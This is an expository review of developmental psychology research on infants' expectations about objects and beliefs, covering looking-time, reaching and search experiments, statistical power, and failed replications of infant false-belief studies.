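A puzzled baby may turn to a parent because an adult's face is informative. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An adult drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and made a surprised or an unsurprised face before showing the infant the ball. After an unsurprised face, infants looked longer at a ball of the improbable colour, as in earlier experiments. After a surprised face, this difference disappeared or reversed.

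The outcomes looked the same in both conditions, so their appearance can't explain the change. The infants seem to have used the adult's face to revise what they expected. This supports the link between looking and expectation, but it is weaker evidence about Dunn and Bremner's measure, because the adult made the face without the infant asking for it and these infants were at least about twice as old as theirs.

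### Smiles, reaches and heart rate

In *Amazed or Amused* (2026), researchers visited 88 six-month-olds at home and showed them two impossible events and possible versions of both. A person presented each event six times, either in full view or with face and body hidden. The researchers had registered the study in advance.

Babies looked at the impossible events more often, but not for longer, and were more likely to reach towards them. Looks were longer when the babies could see the presenter, whether or not the event was possible. Smiles were rare and hard to interpret. With a visible presenter, babies at first smiled most at the impossible events, but after several repetitions they smiled most at the ordinary ones. Heart rate also gave some evidence that babies distinguished the events.

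These results support the idea that babies can notice an impossible event without looking at it for longer. But they are a problem for the violation-of-expectation method, whose central prediction is that babies will look longer at such events. Perhaps a live person at home is so interesting that the event has little effect on how long a baby looks.

Using many measures also raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose researchers would accept longer looks, more frequent looks, reaching, smiling or a change in heart rate as evidence of a violated expectation, and each measure has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the five were independent, at least one would give a false positive about 23% of the time. Registering the study in advance protects against this only if the plan specifies which measures should differ and in which direction.

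### Exploring objects that misbehaved

In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson tested whether seeing an object break a physical rule prompts babies to learn. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, which applied the idea to dogs, describes their procedure. Some of the 11-month-old infants saw an object break a rule about support, solidity or continuity, for example by vanishing behind one screen and reappearing from behind another. Others saw a matched event that broke no rule. The infants could then play with the object and with new ones.

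Infants who had seen an object seem to violate a physical law explored it more, and learned a new fact about it more readily, than infants who had not. Stahl and Kibbe add that these infants preferred the object to a new one, and that how they handled it depended on what it had done. They were more likely to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float.

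Excitement at a violation might make babies handle every object more vigorously, but it would not explain why they dropped floating objects and banged ones that passed through walls. A preference for novelty also does not easily explain why babies chose a familiar toy over a new one. According to Stahl and Kibbe, follow-up experiments ruled out novelty and arousal as explanations.

Perez and Feigenson later showed infants a car that seemed to roll through a wall, then explained the event by revealing a hole in the wall large enough for the car. The infants no longer preferred the car. So their interest in it depended on whether its behaviour was still unexplained, and the appearance of the original event does not easily explain that.

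The 11-month-olds' exploration is better evidence than another long look would be, but they have had several more months to learn about objects than the infants in the drawbridge experiment. It supports the general claim that violations affect what babies do, but it can't show what a particular 4-month-old expected of a screen and a box. Four-month-olds can't take the same test because they have only begun to learn to reach.

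Brain recordings don't require infants to use their hands. Stahl and Kibbe cite Berger and colleagues, who showed babies Wynn's addition events and, after the wrong outcome, recorded frontal brain activity associated with detecting errors. Inferring a mental process from brain activity is easier in adults, because researchers can first use other tasks to find out what each region does. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) did this with 49 adults in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. A region on the left side of the brain that is active when people predict how objects will move responded more to physical violations specifically. The planned analysis of the first 17 participants found nothing consistent, so the researchers used those data to form more specific hypotheses and tested them on the other 32. Testing new participants was the right way to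 follow up an exploratory result, but the findings concern only adults.

### Why infants who look longer don't search

In the drawbridge experiment, some infants of 3½ months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a hidden box. Yet Piaget found that infants don't retrieve a toy from under a cloth until about 8 months. Meltzoff and Moore (1998) describe two proposed explanations. Infants may know about the hidden object but be unable to use that knowledge to guide their actions, or looking times may reflect something simpler than knowledge.

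Researchers have since developed these into at least three accounts:

- Limited action. Babies know that the toy is there, but they can't yet perform one action (removing the cover) in order to perform another (taking the toy).
- Graded representations. A representation is whatever in the baby's brain stands for the hidden toy. It can be weak or strong, and reaching needs a stronger one than looking does.
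- Separate processes. Looking and reaching depend on different systems in the brain, which can develop at different rates.

According to the limited-action account, babies have the competence but their performance doesn't show it. According to the graded account, competence and performance can't be sharply separated, because how well a baby can keep track of a hidden toy is part of what the baby knows.

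The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Test | Limited action | Graded representations | Separate processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same action retrieves a visible or a hidden toy | Equal success | More success with a visible toy | Depends on what the reaching system can represent |
| A direct reach in the dark for a familiar or a new toy | No advantage for the familiar toy | More reaching for the familiar toy | Depends on what the reaching system can represent |
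| Babies who pass the search test but fail the looking test | Rare | Rare | Possible |

One way to test the limited-action account is to remove the need for a complicated action. By 5 to 7 months, babies reach for an object after the lights go out. Spelke (2001) explains that this seems to favour the account because a baby can reach straight for a toy in the dark but not for one behind a barrier, so failure with the barrier may come from the extra action. But she also notes that experiments in which infants learn a trained response to obtain an object are evidence against it.

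### The towel and the button

*Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) reports the best-known of those experiments. Earlier researchers had found that 5-month-olds could get a toy out from under a clear cover but not from under an opaque one. Although both tasks involved a cover, this result doesn't rule out the possibility that the infants lacked the skill to remove it. Babies tend to reach straight for a toy they can see, so they might have knocked the clear cover off by accident.

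Munakata and colleagues therefore put the toy out of reach and taught 7-month-olds to get it by pulling a towel. They then placed either a clear or an opaque screen between baby and toy, so the action was the same whether or not the baby could see the toy. Half of the trials had no toy, to check how often babies pulled the towel just for fun.

One objection, suggested by Baillargeon, was that babies might have taken the opaque screen for a solid wall that the toy couldn't come through. Another was that babies behind the clear screen could see the toy getting closer as they pulled, which might have encouraged them. In a second experiment, the babies instead pushed a button that made the toy slide down a ramp and under the screen. One push was enough, so they had no gradual progress to watch.

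That left the possibility that babies had learned the action only for toys they could see. In a third experiment, they learned to push the button without any toy, with both screens in turn, and then saw a parent use it to get a visible toy and a hidden one equally often. Each experiment tested 12 babies. The average numbers of retrievals, or of pulls and pushes when there was no toy, were as follows, out of a possible seven:

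| Experiment | Clear screen, toy | Clear screen, no toy | Opaque screen, toy | Opaque screen, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Button | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Button, trained without toys | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

In the third experiment, when babies could see a toy, they pushed the button 1.8 more times out of seven than when there was no toy. When the toy was behind the opaque screen, they pushed it only 0.1 more times than when there was no toy. They knew how to get the toy, but when they couldn't see it, they acted almost as if it weren't there.

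The samples were small, and the statistical tests were one-tailed. With two-tailed tests, the first two results would just miss statistical significance, with p-values of about .06 and .07, but the third would still be clear. Another 33 babies dropped out, 28 of them because they didn't meet the training criterion. Munakata and colleagues answer that this doesn't affect the comparison, since the babies who stayed had learned the action. That is fair, but the result may not apply to babies who found the action harder.

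The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that babies fail only because they can't perform the action, but they don't rule out every account in which babies know more than they show. A baby has to remember a hidden toy for a couple of seconds while working the towel or button, and might be able to do either alone but not both at once. Munakata and colleagues accept that someone could still defend the claim of early knowledge by arguing that babies have too little memory, attention or motivation to show what they know.

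### Weak and strong representations

Their own explanation starts from the fact that some nerve cells that respond to an object stay active for a while after it disappears. They suggest that a baby keeps track of a hidden toy through this kind of activity, which grows stronger as experience strengthens the connections between the cells.

Suppose that a baby's representation of a hidden object has a strength from 0 to 1, and that, to use invented numbers, the baby looks longer at an impossible event if the strength is at least 0.2, reaches for a toy in the dark at 0.5, and searches for it under a cloth at 0.7. A baby at 0.3 would look longer at the impossible drawbridge event but would not reach in the dark or search under a cloth. A baby at 0.6 would reach in the dark but not search under a cloth. Searching under a cloth requires a stronger representation because the baby sees a cloth and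 no toy, and the representation has to compete with that visual evidence, which is absent in the dark.

Munakata and colleagues built a small neural network to show that this could work. It learned to predict what it would see next as a barrier hid a ball and then revealed it again. The network had one set of connections for representing the ball, and separate outputs for looking and reaching. The reaching output started learning later and learned more slowly. Partway through training, the looking output responded to hidden balls, while the reaching output responded to visible balls but barely to hidden ones, which matches the behaviour of 7-month-olds.

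The researchers then froze parts of the network. When they stopped the reaching output from learning but let the representation improve, reaching for hidden balls became about as good as in the full network. When they froze the representation instead, reaching improved less and still depended on how long the ball had been out of sight. So in the network, better representations alone could close the gap between looking and reaching. The simulation can't show that this happens in babies, because the designers chose to make reaching lag. The network also saw only one kind of event, with a single hiding place, and critics doubted that it would generalize as infants do.

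A better test is whether the account predicts something new. Shinskey and Munakata, in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, reasoned that babies should have a stronger representation of a toy they have seen many times. They should therefore search for it more when it is hidden, even though they prefer new toys when they can see them. The researchers let 24 seven-month-olds reach for one clay object until they lost interest, then offered them that object or new ones, with the lights on or off. The percentages of trials on which babies reached were:

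| | Familiar object | New object |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on | 39% | 88% |
| Lights off | 32% | 20% |

With the lights on, 20 of the babies reached more for new objects and none reached more for the familiar one. With the lights off, 13 reached more for the familiar object and 3 reached more for new ones. The limited-action account doesn't predict this reversal, because the reach was equally simple for both kinds of object.

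The result less clearly favours graded representations over full knowledge combined with poor memory, because a baby might understand that all hidden objects persist but forget a new one sooner than a familiar one. Shinskey and Munakata acknowledge this, but argue that if defenders of early knowledge keep adding reasons why babies fail to show it, the knowledge explains less and less.

The two sides may partly disagree about what "knowledge" means. Forgetting the toy is a failure of performance if knowledge is a general rule that a baby applies to objects it remembers, but a loss of knowledge if knowing that the toy is there consists of keeping it in mind. For experiments to test this disagreement, each side would have to state in advance when babies should succeed and when they should fail. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) think that most theories in the field are too vague for this, and that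 researchers often use experiments to illustrate their own position rather than to test it.

The separate-processes account is also hard to exclude. Adults have one visual pathway that mainly identifies objects and another that mainly locates them and guides action. If looking times depended on the first and reaching on the second, babies might have a good representation of a hidden toy for looking but none for reaching. Munakata and colleagues said they had no reason to prefer a single representation to two.

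But separate pathways can't easily explain every difference between looking and reaching. In Piaget's task with places A and B, babies sometimes look at B, where the toy is, while reaching for A. Both responses depend on the toy's location, so they could well use the same pathway. It would explain the difference if the baby's representation of that location were strong enough to guide looking but too weak to guide reaching.

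### Toddlers and solid barriers

Two-year-olds can easily open doors and search under things, but they still fail some search tasks about facts that infants seem to know. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, turned infant looking-time experiments on solidity into search tasks for 153 two-year-olds. In one task, a ball fell behind a screen after the experimenters had put in a hidden shelf that blocked its path. Children who took the shelf into account would have looked on top of it, but the two-year-olds first searched where they had seen the ball in earlier trials. They made the same kind of mistake when the experimenters took a shelf away, and when a barrier blocked sideways movement.

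Two-year-olds may know less about solidity than researchers had inferred from infants' looking. To check, Hood, Cole-Davies and Dias (2003), in *Looking and search measures of object knowledge in preschool children*, gave the same children a looking test and a search test. An object rolled behind a screen, and the top of a solid wall, visible above the screen, showed where the object had to stop. All the children looked longer at impossible outcomes than at possible ones. When they had to find the object, most 3-year-olds succeeded, but significantly fewer 2½-year-olds did.

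The toddlers could easily make the movements, so a limited ability to act can't explain their failures as it was meant to explain those of 7-month-olds. The graded account doesn't fit well either. If a representation is strong enough for looking at 4 months and gets stronger with experience, it is surprising that it is still too weak for searching two years later. A defender of this account would have to say that the children have a strong representation of the ball but still a weak one of how the ball, the wall and the hiding place fit together.

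Rachel Keen, a psychologist who worked on a similar task with a row of doors, emphasised the difference between recognising a wrong outcome and predicting the right one. To choose a door, a child has to:

1. notice the visible part of the barrier;
2. realise that it continues down behind the doors and will stop the ball;
3. keep track of the ball after it disappears;
4. work out which door is next to the place where it stops;
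5. open that door, and not one that worked earlier.

In the looking test, the experimenter reveals the ball, and the child only has to notice that it is on the wrong side of the wall. Similarly, people can often see that a word is misspelled without being able to spell it correctly.

In other experiments with doors, toddlers searched better when they could see part of the hidden object close to the correct door. When they could see only the barrier through a window, they did no better than chance. They may know where a hidden object is when they can still see part of it, but have trouble inferring its place from a separate landmark such as the barrier.

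Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, discuss another possibility, that young children need more time to work out the answer. They cite an experiment in which Mash and colleagues gave 2-year-olds extra time to think about the event and plan their search, but the extra time didn't help.

Adult rhesus macaques, which are skilled with their hands, make similar mistakes. Haddad (2008) describes experiments in which macaques searched for a dropped apple under a shelf that must have stopped it, although they retrieved it correctly if they could see it land. They did much better when the object's path alone showed where it was hidden. In that task, a rolling plum either stopped behind the first panel or continued behind the second, and the monkeys could tell which by whether it crossed the gap. This suggests that tracking an object's path may be a separate ability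 from working out what it must have hit. If so, a child could have a reliable sense of where hidden objects are while still making poor use of the fact that solid objects can't pass through each other.

### Looking ahead and looking afterwards

In search tasks, children have to predict where an object will be and act on that prediction. Anticipatory looking requires much less action, because the child only has to look towards the place where something is about to happen. Daum and colleagues measured both anticipatory looking and looking time in 24 nine-month-olds.

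The babies watched an animated fish swim under a disc in the middle of the screen, come out on one side and poke a toy duck or turtle. After eight showings, the duck and turtle swapped places. The fish then went either to the same toy in its new place or to the other toy in the old place. The babies looked for 9.6 seconds on average when the fish went to the other toy, and for 7.3 seconds when it went to the same toy. Nineteen of the 24 looked longer when it went to the other toy. The usual interpretation is that they expected the fish to keep the same goal.

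Daum and colleagues also recorded where babies looked while the fish was still under the disc. They used only the first test trial, before the babies had seen where the fish would go after the swap. Six babies looked towards the old toy, 9 looked towards the old place, and the other 9 made no prediction in time. The researchers compared the 19 babies who looked longer at the new-toy event with the 6 who predicted the old toy, and concluded that the two measures disagree.

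That comparison exaggerates the disagreement. A baby who looks at random has about an even chance of looking longer at the new toy event, but a much smaller chance of making a correct prediction in time. The test also treated the 24 babies as 48. Of the 15 babies who made a prediction, 6 chose the toy and 9 chose the place, about what guessing would produce. The result gives no sign that babies predicted the fish's goal, but it doesn't show that they predicted something else.

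A second experiment, with 24 people at each age, gives clearer evidence about prediction. After the toys had swapped places, the percentages of trials on which people predicted each option were:

| Age | Old toy, new place | Old place, new toy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 48% |
| 12 months | 27% | 42% |
| 2 years | 42% | 40% |
| 3 years | 58% | 27% |
| Adults | 59% | 15% |

Children's predictions shifted from the place to the toy only at around 3 years. Daum and colleagues say that looking time and prediction therefore give different results for most of early childhood. But they didn't measure looking time in this experiment, so the claim about older children relies on earlier evidence that babies' looking times already depend on the goal.

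They also found a simpler explanation for the looking times. While the babies were getting used to the event, they spent 45% of the time looking at the toy that the fish visited and only 15% looking at the other one. The unvisited toy was therefore less familiar, which could be why they looked longer when the fish went to it. If so, the two measures might agree, since neither would show that babies had an expectation about the fish's goal. However, infants in similar experiments don't look longer at the new goal when a rod replaces the human hand, or when the hand moves in an unfamiliar way. Novelty should have had the same effect on those infants, provided that they divided their attention between the toys as the babies watching the fish did.

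All six babies who predicted the old toy also looked longer at the new toy event. Daum and colleagues take this as a hint that judging an outcome afterwards develops first and makes prediction possible later, as one would expect if prediction needs a stronger representation. But 19 of the 24 babies looked longer at the new toy event, so six babies picked at random would all have done so about 20% of the time.

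Prediction and looking time sometimes agree. Cannon and Woodward found that 11-month-olds predicted which toy a human hand would reach for, in a task where the hand stayed in view and the babies had more time. Stahl and Kibbe cite an experiment by Téglás and Bonatti in which infants looked ahead along the most probable path of a hidden object, and looked longer when it took a different path. So the disagreement in the fish experiment may depend on the task.

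Daum and colleagues offer two explanations for it. Babies may need more than the 0.9 seconds the fish was completely hidden to work out its goal, or they may use separate systems for where things are and what they are, and combine the two only later. Keeping the fish under the disc for longer would help to tell these explanations apart. If time is the problem, the babies' first glances might still go to the old place, but later ones should move to the old toy before the fish comes out.

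## How well the findings replicate

Babies are hard to recruit and often too fussy to finish a session, so many of the experiments described so far had only 10 to 25 infants per group. Experiments that small can easily miss a real effect, and they tend to overestimate the size of the effects they do find. Researchers have since repeated some well-known infant experiments with larger samples and failed to reproduce several of the results. Experiments on whether infants understand false beliefs have caused the most argument.

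### How many infants an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment gives a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In Kunin and colleagues' meta-analysis, infants looked longer at unexpected events by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If every baby sees both events, the number of babies needed to detect an effect of that size is roughly:

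n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level for a two-tailed test, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. A more exact calculation gives about 95 babies. With 25, the power is a little under 30%.

This treats 0.29 as a paired effect, which is the average difference between a baby's two looks divided by the spread of those differences. If the 0.29 is instead relative to the spread of looking times, the answer depends on how closely each baby's two looks are correlated. The two versions agree only if the correlation is 0.5. Other assumptions give quite different numbers:

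| Assumption | Infants needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Paired effect of 0.29 | 95 |
| 0.29 relative to looking times, which correlate at 0.7 | 58 |
| 0.29 relative to looking times, which correlate at 0.3 | 133 |
| Paired effect of 0.166, the lower of Kunin and colleagues' estimates after allowing for publication bias | 287 |
| 0.29, with different infants seeing each event | 376 (188 per group) |

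According to its published power analysis, ManyBabies 5 needs at least 1,280 infants for a 96% chance of detecting effects of 0.2 standard deviations. The formula above gives only about 345 for a paired effect of that size. ManyBabies 5 probably needs more because it tests how a preference changes with age, exposure and complexity, and such a change is harder to detect than the preference itself.

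Low power makes disagreements between laboratories hard to interpret. If two laboratories each ran the same experiment with 25 infants and the true paired effect was 0.29 standard deviations, only one would get a significant result about 40% of the time. Low power also inflates published effects. With 25 infants, an effect has to reach about 0.41 standard deviations to be significant, so every significant result would overestimate the true effect by at least 40%.

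### Low test-retest reliability

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measure ranks the same babies in the same order on two occasions. It tends to be low for differences in looking time, partly because subtracting one look from the other removes what is stable about the baby, such as a tendency to stare at everything for a long time, but keeps the noise in both looks. If each look has a reliability of 0.6, and looking times at the two events correlate at 0.5 across babies, the reliability of the difference is only (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

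An unreliable measure can still reveal an effect in a group. If every baby looked longer at the unexpected event by the same amount, any measured differences between babies would be noise and the reliability would be zero, but the group average would still be above zero. Low reliability is a problem when researchers want to know which babies have an ability, or whether those who pass one test also pass another. The highest correlation they can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a looking test had a reliability of 0.2 and a search test 0.8, the two would correlate at only 0.4 even if they measured the same ability. So a weak correlation between two tests doesn't show that they measure different things.

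### Choices that differ between laboratories

Researchers also have to decide when a trial ends, which babies to exclude and how to code their looks. Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, reviewed 15 violation-of-expectation studies on false beliefs and found that their settings varied, with no consensus on which to use. A researcher who can choose the settings after seeing the data has several chances of finding a significant result.

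Rubio-Fernández looked at the distribution of the p-values to check for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. When there is no effect and researchers report every result honestly, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05. With p-hacking, they tend to pile up just below .05. A real effect produces mostly very small p-values. At 80% power, about 74% of significant results have a p-value below .01, and fewer than 4% have one between .04 and .05. She concluded that the distribution suggested there had been no p-hacking.

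That counts in favour of the original studies, but we can't tell from the published p-values how many failed experiments went unpublished. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, say that many null results on this topic were never published. They also count 15 publications that used violation of expectation to study false beliefs, 11 of them by Baillargeon and her former students. Any hidden flaw in that group's procedure could affect all 11.

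Rubio-Fernández was more concerned about how accurately the studies measured attention. She recommends that researchers report how long babies looked away as well as how long they looked, give theoretical reasons for their settings, and publish any pilot data they used to choose them. Pilot data matter because trying three trial lengths and keeping the one that works is part of the experiment.

### The experiment on false beliefs

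In the standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, one doll hides a toy and leaves, and another doll moves it. The experimenter asks where the first doll will look for the toy. Four-year-olds typically name the place where the doll left it. Most 3-year-olds name the place where it is now, as if the doll knew what they know. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) distinguishes tests like this, in which children answer a direct question, from tests that record what children do spontaneously.

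Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, designed a test without any questions. It had three stages:

1. Familiarization. A woman behind the display played with a toy slice of watermelon and hid it in a green box, which stood opposite a yellow one. In two further trials, she reached into the green box as if to get it.
2. A change. The baby saw one of four events that left the woman with a true or false belief about where the toy was.
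3. Test. The woman reached into one of the boxes and stopped with her hand inside. The researchers timed how long the baby looked.

The four versions worked like this:

| What the baby saw | Toy is in | Woman thinks it is in | Babies should look longer if she reaches into |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watched the yellow box move towards the green one and back | Green | Green | Yellow |
| She watched the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
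| The toy moved to the yellow box while she could not see | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| She watched the toy move to the yellow box, then it moved back while she could not see | Green | Yellow | Green |

The 56 infants were split evenly between these four versions. Half of each group saw her reach into one box, and half saw her reach into the other. In all four versions, infants looked reliably longer at the reach that was predicted to draw longer looks.

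This design rules out several simple explanations. A baby who expected the woman to go wherever the toy was would have given the opposite result in the two false-belief versions. When she thought the toy was in the yellow box, babies looked longer if she reached into the green one, even though that was the only box they had seen her reach into before. Novelty could therefore explain only the versions in which she thought the toy was in the green box.

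Each combination of version and reach had only seven babies. The published statistics for the two false-belief versions imply a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, around five times the average in Kunin and colleagues' meta-analysis. Of the 28 babies in those versions, 14 saw her reach where she falsely thought the toy was and 14 saw her reach where it really was. With groups of that size, a difference has to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant. The experiment would therefore probably have missed an effect of typical size, and any significant result would have greatly exaggerated it. Still, the p-value was below .0004, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

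The researchers excluded 14 other infants, four of them because they looked for more than 3 standard deviations longer or shorter than the average for their condition. Each group had only seven babies, so those four exclusions could noticeably change the averages. In a group of eight, no baby can be 3 standard deviations from an average that includes that baby, so the researchers must have used a larger group or left the baby out of the calculation.

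Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds have at least a rudimentary understanding that people act on their beliefs and that those beliefs can be false. They considered a simpler explanation, that babies have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. They preferred their own partly because they assume that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour, which is the point in dispute. They also cited experiments in which infants predicted where a person would search when she had to work out a toy's location from clues. A rule about where people last saw things doesn't cover that case, so the simpler explanation would need another rule.

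### What a failed replication can mean

If another laboratory repeats the experiment and babies look equally long at both reaches, there are at least three possible verdicts:

- The effect is absent. Babies don't look longer at a reach that conflicts with a person's belief, and the original result came from luck or from choices in the analysis. A large, close replication supports this if the babies also succeed at an easier version of the same task.
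- The task fails to elicit it. Babies might have the ability, but they are bored, confused or not trying to predict anything. Failure at the easier version points to this verdict.
- The interpretation is wrong. Babies really do look longer, but for a reason other than the person's belief. Longer looking when nobody is there to hold a belief would be evidence for this.

More infants help to decide whether an effect is absent, but they can't show whether a task measures beliefs.

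### Powell and colleagues' replication

In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues first tried to reproduce the false-belief experiments because they wanted to build on them. They adapted the version in which the woman falsely thinks the toy is in the green box. Their first sample was more than 2.5 times as large as those in the earlier studies, and they later tested a second sample with a revised procedure. They found no evidence in either sample that babies of about 18 months expected the person to act on her false belief.

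Their design also distinguishes belief from ignorance. A baby might understand that the person doesn't know where the toy is without working out where she thinks it is:

| What the baby takes into account | Longer look when the person reaches for |
|---|---|
| Her false belief | The toy's real place |
| Only that she doesn't know where the toy is | Neither |
| Only where the toy is | The place where she left it |

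The looking times matched the middle row. Powell and colleagues suggest that 18-month-olds may keep track of who knows what without consistently representing the content of a false belief. But a bored baby would also look equally long at both reaches. The study had no trials in which the person had a true belief, so the researchers couldn't check whether babies formed any expectation in this version of the task. The result could therefore mean that the effect is absent or that the task failed to produce it.

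They had more success with a helping task devised by David Buttelmann and colleagues. A woman put a toy tiger in one of two boxes and left. A second experimenter moved the tiger to the other box and locked both. The woman came back and tugged at the box where she had left the tiger. Of 94 infants, 59 went to the box that now held it, more than expected by chance. The infants may have understood that she thought the tiger was in the first box. But they could also have chosen the other box if they realised only that she wanted to find the tiger and didn't know where it was.

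In the original helping experiment, infants more often opened the box an adult was tugging if she had watched the toy being moved. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues report that several laboratories have reproduced this difference between the conditions, but not the finding that infants chose the expected box more often than chance in each condition. Another laboratory found no effect, although in its first experiment the boxes were much closer to the child.

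### The original authors' replies

In a 2018 commentary, Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Victoria Southgate argued that many of the failed replications had changed the procedure in ways that could hide the effect. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, who include many of the researchers who ran those replications, responded to each objection.

In some replications, the person switched boxes from one familiarization trial to the next, which might have stopped babies from forming a clear idea of what she wanted. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues point out that at least one successful study had also alternated between the hiding places. Some of the changes were deliberate, because the original familiarization in the green-box version had made the expected reach the more familiar one. Nobody had explained in advance why only the original procedure should work.

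Baillargeon and her co-authors also objected to the length of the test trials in a replication by Dörrenberg and colleagues, which was fixed, whereas the original trials ended when the baby looked away for two seconds. In a long trial, babies may lose interest in both outcomes, which would erase the difference in looking time. When Baillargeon and her co-authors reanalysed only the first 10 seconds, babies in the false-belief condition looked longer at the unexpected reach.

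That reanalysis is weak evidence because Poulin-Dubois and colleagues chose the 10-second limit after inspecting the data. More than half of the children had not yet looked away for two seconds by then, so the original rule would not have ended their trials. They also applied the limit to the true-belief condition, where only 14 of 26 children looked longer at the unexpected reach. If children don't look longer at an unexpected reach when the person knows where the toy is, it is hard to attribute their longer looking in the false-belief condition to her false belief.

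Another suggestion was that when babies take several tests in one session, the earlier tests may affect how they respond to the later ones. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues reply that the studies varied the order of the tests and reported no order effects. But order effects can be hard to detect in a small sample, so the suggestion seems harder to dismiss than they imply.

Positive results have continued to appear. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, showed infants a person who had not seen a ball being moved from a box to a cup. Someone told her, "The ball is in the cup!", and infants then looked longer if she reached for the box. They did not show this pattern if the speaker said only "The ball and the cup!" One of the researchers, Hyun-joo Song, had earlier published false-belief experiments with Onishi and Baillargeon,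 so this is not a fully independent replication. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues think the question is open, and that an earlier result deserves no more trust than a later one just because it came first.

### The failure to replicate Southgate, Senju and Csibra

In 2007 Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used anticipatory looking to test whether 2-year-olds predict what a person with a false belief will do. Anticipatory looking tests prediction more directly than looking time does. The experiment became one of the main pieces of evidence that young children understand false beliefs, although the researchers had analysed data from only 20 children.

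In the experiment, a woman stands behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hides a ball in one box while she watches. A light and a sound come on, and 2.75 seconds later she reaches through the window above the ball. The same thing then happens with the other box. In the test, she turns away after the puppet has hidden the ball, and the puppet takes the ball away altogether. She turns back, and the light and sound come on again. A child who takes account of her false belief should look to the window above the box where she last saw the ball.

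Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the 2007 experiment in Copenhagen and Budapest with 160 children of about 25 months. Southgate and Csibra took part. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and used the original videos, with a bell in place of the ringing telephone that made the woman turn away. As in 2007, they included only children who had looked to the correct window on the second familiarization trial, since there was no reason to expect the others to predict anything in the test.

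Of the 90 children left after 70 were excluded for inattention, errors and similar problems, only 49 (54%) had passed that trial. Of those 49, 22 (45%) looked to the correct side in the test. Guessing would give about half in both cases.

The first of these results undermines the second. On the familiarization trial, the woman knew where the ball was, so a child could predict her reach without thinking about a false belief. If children were looking at random, about half would pass by luck, and keeping only those who passed would not pick out children who were making predictions. The same may have been true in the original study, where 20 of 31 passed, a proportion that could easily arise by chance. Kampis and colleagues accept this point. They also found that children tended to look in the test to the same side as before, which could be mistaken for a prediction whenever that side was correct.

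The researchers concluded that the 2007 effect isn't reliable and should no longer count as evidence that children of this age attribute false beliefs. They did not conclude that 2-year-olds lack the ability, because the task had failed to elicit even a simple prediction. In one related experiment, adults who could surely work out the answer also failed to look to the correct place. The videos may also have become dated and held the children's attention less well. The researchers excluded 34% of the children for inattention, compared with 6% in the original study, though the two studies applied their exclusion rules differently.

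Kampis and colleagues also found that the original article misstated the period in which a look counted as a prediction as 1.75 seconds instead of 2.75. Their result was much the same with either length, but another laboratory could have run the wrong analysis without knowing it.

### ManyBabies 2

The next step was to find a task in which toddlers do make predictions. ManyBabies 2 developed new videos and reported its results in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). In pilot studies, toddlers and adults looked ahead to where a character was going when they only had to consider its goal. The main experiment tested whether their anticipatory looks depended on whether the character knew something or was ignorant of it.

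The 703 adults distinguished knowledge from ignorance, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so as predicted. The researchers call the toddlers' results less conclusive and leave open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or the task limited their performance.

This result is more informative than the failure in Copenhagen and Budapest because the pilot studies showed that toddlers could make predictions in this kind of task. With so many toddlers, the study was also unlikely to miss a large effect because of low power. But the main task was harder than the pilot because toddlers had to keep track of what the character had seen, so they might have understood the difference but not used it in time to make a prediction. Powell and colleagues reproduced earlier evidence, from a different kind of task, that 2-year-olds are sensitive to another person's ignorance. If that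 evidence is right, the toddlers probably struggled with the demands of the task rather than with understanding the difference.

ManyBabies 2 also did not test false beliefs. A toddler could fail to distinguish knowledge from ignorance in this task and still look longer in Onishi and Baillargeon's false-belief task. That would be surprising, though, because representing a mistaken belief seems harder than noticing that someone is ignorant.

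### When the effect appears but belief may not explain it

Some replications have produced the original looking pattern in ways that make it harder to explain as infants' understanding of beliefs. Burnside, Severdija and Poulin-Dubois repeated a scenario like Onishi and Baillargeon's with a toy crane in place of the woman, and infants showed the same pattern of looking times. Adults who saw the events did not attribute beliefs to the crane. According to Poulin-Dubois and colleagues, Baillargeon had approved the procedure.

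The crane result suggests that something simpler than an understanding of beliefs can produce the pattern. Alternatively, infants may attribute beliefs to too many things, including cranes. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying whether the crane behaves like something alive. If infants are attributing beliefs, the effect should be stronger when it does.

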